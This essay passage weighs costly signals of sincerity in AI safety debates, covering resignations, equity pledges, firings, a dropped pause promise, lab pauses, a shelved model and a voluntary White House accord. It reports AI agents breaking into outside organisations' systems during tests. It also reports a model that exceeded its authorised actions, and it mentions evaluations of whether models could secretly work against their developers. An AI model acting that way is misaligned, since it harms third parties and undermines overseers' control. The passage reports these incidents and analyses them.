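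Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, his former employer. On 9 November, at an event at Stanford University, the political scientist Robert Reich asked him whether keeping them hurt his credibility. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that Coxon agreed the shares were "blood money" and gave the answer in the headline. He also said he would donate the money if he thought that would change anything. People on social media mocked him, and a few days later he pledged the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

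Coxon's promise isn't a sacrifice yet. He hasn't said how many shares he has or which organisations will benefit. OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027, and outsiders can judge the promise once the organisations announce what they have received. For now, his resignation is better evidence of his sincerity because he has already given something up. Keeping the shares isn't strong evidence that he is insincere, since he could believe that OpenAI endangers everyone and still want the money.

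Anthropic's seven co-founders have made a much larger promise, to give away 80 percent of their equity. That share was worth $112 billion at the public offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The article also quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Even if the founders keep their promise in full, the remaining 20 percent will be worth $28 billion at that price, an average of $4 billion each, so they will still have a large financial interest in what the public thinks of AI.

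Coxon's evidence about the danger is harder to assess than his sincerity. In November he wrote that a chart in Anthropic's presentation to investors had been a major factor in his decision to leave. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026) describes the chart, which shows Anthropic's training methods becoming more efficient between July 2024 and October 2026, so that training the same model takes less computing power. Coxon thought the curve showed that progress was speeding up, and that AI systems would soon be making such improvements themselves.

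The chart has no numbers on its vertical axis, and according to a footnote, its points are only illustrative and based on internal approximations. Omar Khattab, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said the footnote left the chart without any content. A former Anthropic employee replied that the footnote was standard legal language and that people should take the chart seriously. Coxon acknowledged the chart doesn't strictly imply runaway progress. He said he would like to discuss the actual figures but wouldn't break his confidentiality agreement. His resignation suggests what he saw inside the company alarmed him, but outsiders can't check whether he was right to be alarmed.

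People who share Coxon's fears don't always resign. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Coxon said at Stanford that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, since he might have done more good by staying to work on safety. Researchers who stay may therefore still believe their own warnings.

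### Attention, and losses nobody expected

Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Less than a month later he testified before the New York City Council, as news.at's *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026) reported. Few 27-year-old researchers have an audience like that, and some would give up a lot to get one.

Coxon could hardly have counted on the attention, though. He told the news agency AFP that he was "very surprised by everything", and its reporter thought the media storm had taken a toll on him. The next person who resigns from an AI company will know that resigning can make someone famous, so a similar post from her will be slightly weaker evidence of sincerity. The difference will be small because most people who resign will still get far less attention than Coxon did.

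People can also suffer losses they didn't expect. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had written publicly, as an OpenAI employee, that AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* also quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

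OpenAI said it fired the researchers for mishandling sensitive information and not for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this and believe the company fired them for their safety advocacy. They say it never explained in writing what information it meant, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

If they are right, they were fired for their criticism. But Korbak's post suggests that he thought he could criticise the company safely, and a loss he didn't expect can't show how strongly he believed what he said. The firings may give readers more reason to think that future critics mean what they say, because an OpenAI employee who writes the same thing now has reason to think she could be fired for it.

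### What someone who thinks the risk is low could give up

Omar, the sceptic from the earlier panel, puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent. He doesn't work for an AI company, so he can't resign from one. An engineer can show faith in a bridge by standing under it, but if Omar lives as though AI were safe, he runs the same risk as everyone else, including people who are terrified. An audience therefore can't tell from his calm whether he believes his own estimate.

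Some sceptics do have something to lose. A researcher at an organisation founded to reduce AI risk might conclude that the danger is small and say so publicly, even if she loses her job and some of her friends as a result. Her statement would be at least as good a sign of sincerity as Coxon's resignation. An academic sceptic could refuse consulting work from AI companies. That would show that nobody had paid for his opinion, but a pessimist could refuse the same work.

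A company that thinks the danger is small could promise to pay if it turns out to be wrong, although, like an ordinary bet, the promise couldn't cover extinction. Suppose the company sets aside $10 billion for victims in case one of its systems kills more than a thousand people in the next five years. The expected cost is $10 million if it thinks the chance of this is one in a thousand, but $500 million if it privately thinks the chance is 5 percent. The promise would be a credibility-enhancing display, because only a company that believes its systems are safe would expect it to cost little.

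Companies write about safety in much less binding terms. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analysed 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, collected by July 2025. The companies presented preventing harm as a duty they shared with users and governments, but didn't make clear who would face consequences if harm occurred. In one document, Google urged governments to be cautious about changing liability law and warned that the wrong rules might place unfair blame or stifle innovation. The paper is openly critical of the industry, and its method depends a lot on interpretation. Google's warning could also be correct. Still, accepting liability is one of the few sacrifices that would show a company believes its own reassurances, and the companies don't offer to do so in these documents.

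Audiences that look for sacrifices will find more among people who fear AI than among sceptics, partly because those who fear AI have more opportunities to make them. Their sacrifices show only that some of them are sincere, and many sceptics may be just as sincere.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

It makes little sense to ask whether a company sincerely believes something, because its executives, investors and employees may all want different things. But people can ask what a promise requires the company to give up and what would happen if the company broke it.

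Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy and dropped that promise, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

The original promise cost Anthropic little to make and would have been expensive only if the company had to keep it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pause would lose Anthropic $20 billion in sales and that breaking the promise would do $2 billion of damage to its reputation. The company would then have a financial reason to break the promise in any real emergency. By withdrawing it beforehand, it might lose only $500 million of goodwill. A promise is worth much less if the company can rewrite it whenever it likes.

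Anyone could check the change by comparing the old and new versions of the policy. Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to make it, which was to avoid falling behind competitors, but it may also have wanted to be honest. If Anthropic's leaders had come to think that pausing alone would only let less careful companies take the lead, they were right to stop promising to do so. Amodei argued much the same in his January essay. The public is better off knowing that the company won't pause than relying on a promise the company doesn't intend to keep. But the change makes Anthropic's other voluntary promises less believable, because the company has shown that it will withdraw an important one.

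### The pauses of summer 2026

In August, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026), after the discovery that its AI agents had probably broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic halted some outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

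These pauses were a bigger sacrifice than signing a statement or giving a speech, since every idle week helped competitors. But neither company has given a figure for what it lost. The public also had to take their word that the work had stopped, because outsiders can see when a company releases a model but not what it is training.

OpenAI has since made its progress a little easier to follow. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that the company published data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had improved during the first stage of training, and proposed that other companies do the same. If every company published such figures regularly, a real slowdown might show up in them, but someone independent would need to check the figures because they would come from the companies themselves.

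The pauses are weak evidence that either company would stop because of a danger that hadn't yet caused any trouble. After their systems had broken into other organisations, the companies had to find out what had gone wrong and could have faced lawsuits if it happened again. Any company with a serious security failure might stop work for those reasons, even if its leaders didn't believe AI could cause human extinction. Anthropic was also three months away from selling shares to the public, and investors would have wanted to know that it had the problem under control. Speaking at Stanford, Coxon suggested another motive, saying that the companies give "lip service to slowing down" to prevent a mass exodus of employees.

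These motives matter when a listener tries to predict what a company will do next. If it paused because of lawsuits and bad publicity, it may not pause for a danger that only its own researchers can see.

### The model OpenAI held back

In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its most advanced model. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The release had been planned for October, so the decision cost OpenAI at least some weeks of sales.

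This looks more like a precaution than the August pauses do, because OpenAI acted on test results before customers had the model. But a model that exceeds its authority is also a bad product, since a business that asks an AI agent to update one database doesn't want it to change three others. Legal exposure or a wish to look responsible before a possible share sale could also explain the decision. Because the tests were internal, the public couldn't tell how serious the problem was.

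By late November, OpenAI had released a successor, Astra 6.2, according to Mowshowitz. Customers waited less than two months beyond the planned date for a new version. OpenAI may have fixed the problem quickly, or competition may have led it to accept a risk it had refused in September, and the length of the delay doesn't show which. An outside tester could give both versions the same tasks to find out whether the newer one was better at staying within its limits.

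### A promise that was "morally binding"

On 29 September, Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House. They promised strong internal controls and several layers of internal and external review. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the commitments were voluntary and no court can enforce them. Mowshowitz, in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, still considered it real progress.

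Signing the accord required almost no sacrifice from the companies, and may even have benefited them by improving their relations with the president and weakening the case for stricter laws. Everyone could see who had signed, but "strong internal controls" is too vague for anyone to say when a company has broken its word. The way to tell whether a company took the accord seriously is to look at what it did afterwards.

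On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent organisations to assess its models and safeguards, and said that this fulfilled its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but pointed out that Altman had promised more on 12 September, when he said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's announcement didn't mention that promise. A company that has made two promises can keep the weaker one and publicise that.

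Anthropic has given staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, what it calls "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems. It withheld some information that it said was at high risk of leaking, including the designs of its models. A company has a legitimate reason to protect designs that competitors would want to copy, but new designs may also be a source of danger. The three researchers fired by OpenAI had warned that certain designs could make AI systems harder to understand or control.

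Outside evaluators can help the public only if they can publish what they find. METR said OpenAI had removed some findings from what METR could share about an earlier trial. Apollo Research, one of the four organisations in the new agreements, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. It will publish two reports on whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions and whether the company's safeguards would detect this.

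OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish important information from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, without revealing what the employee said.
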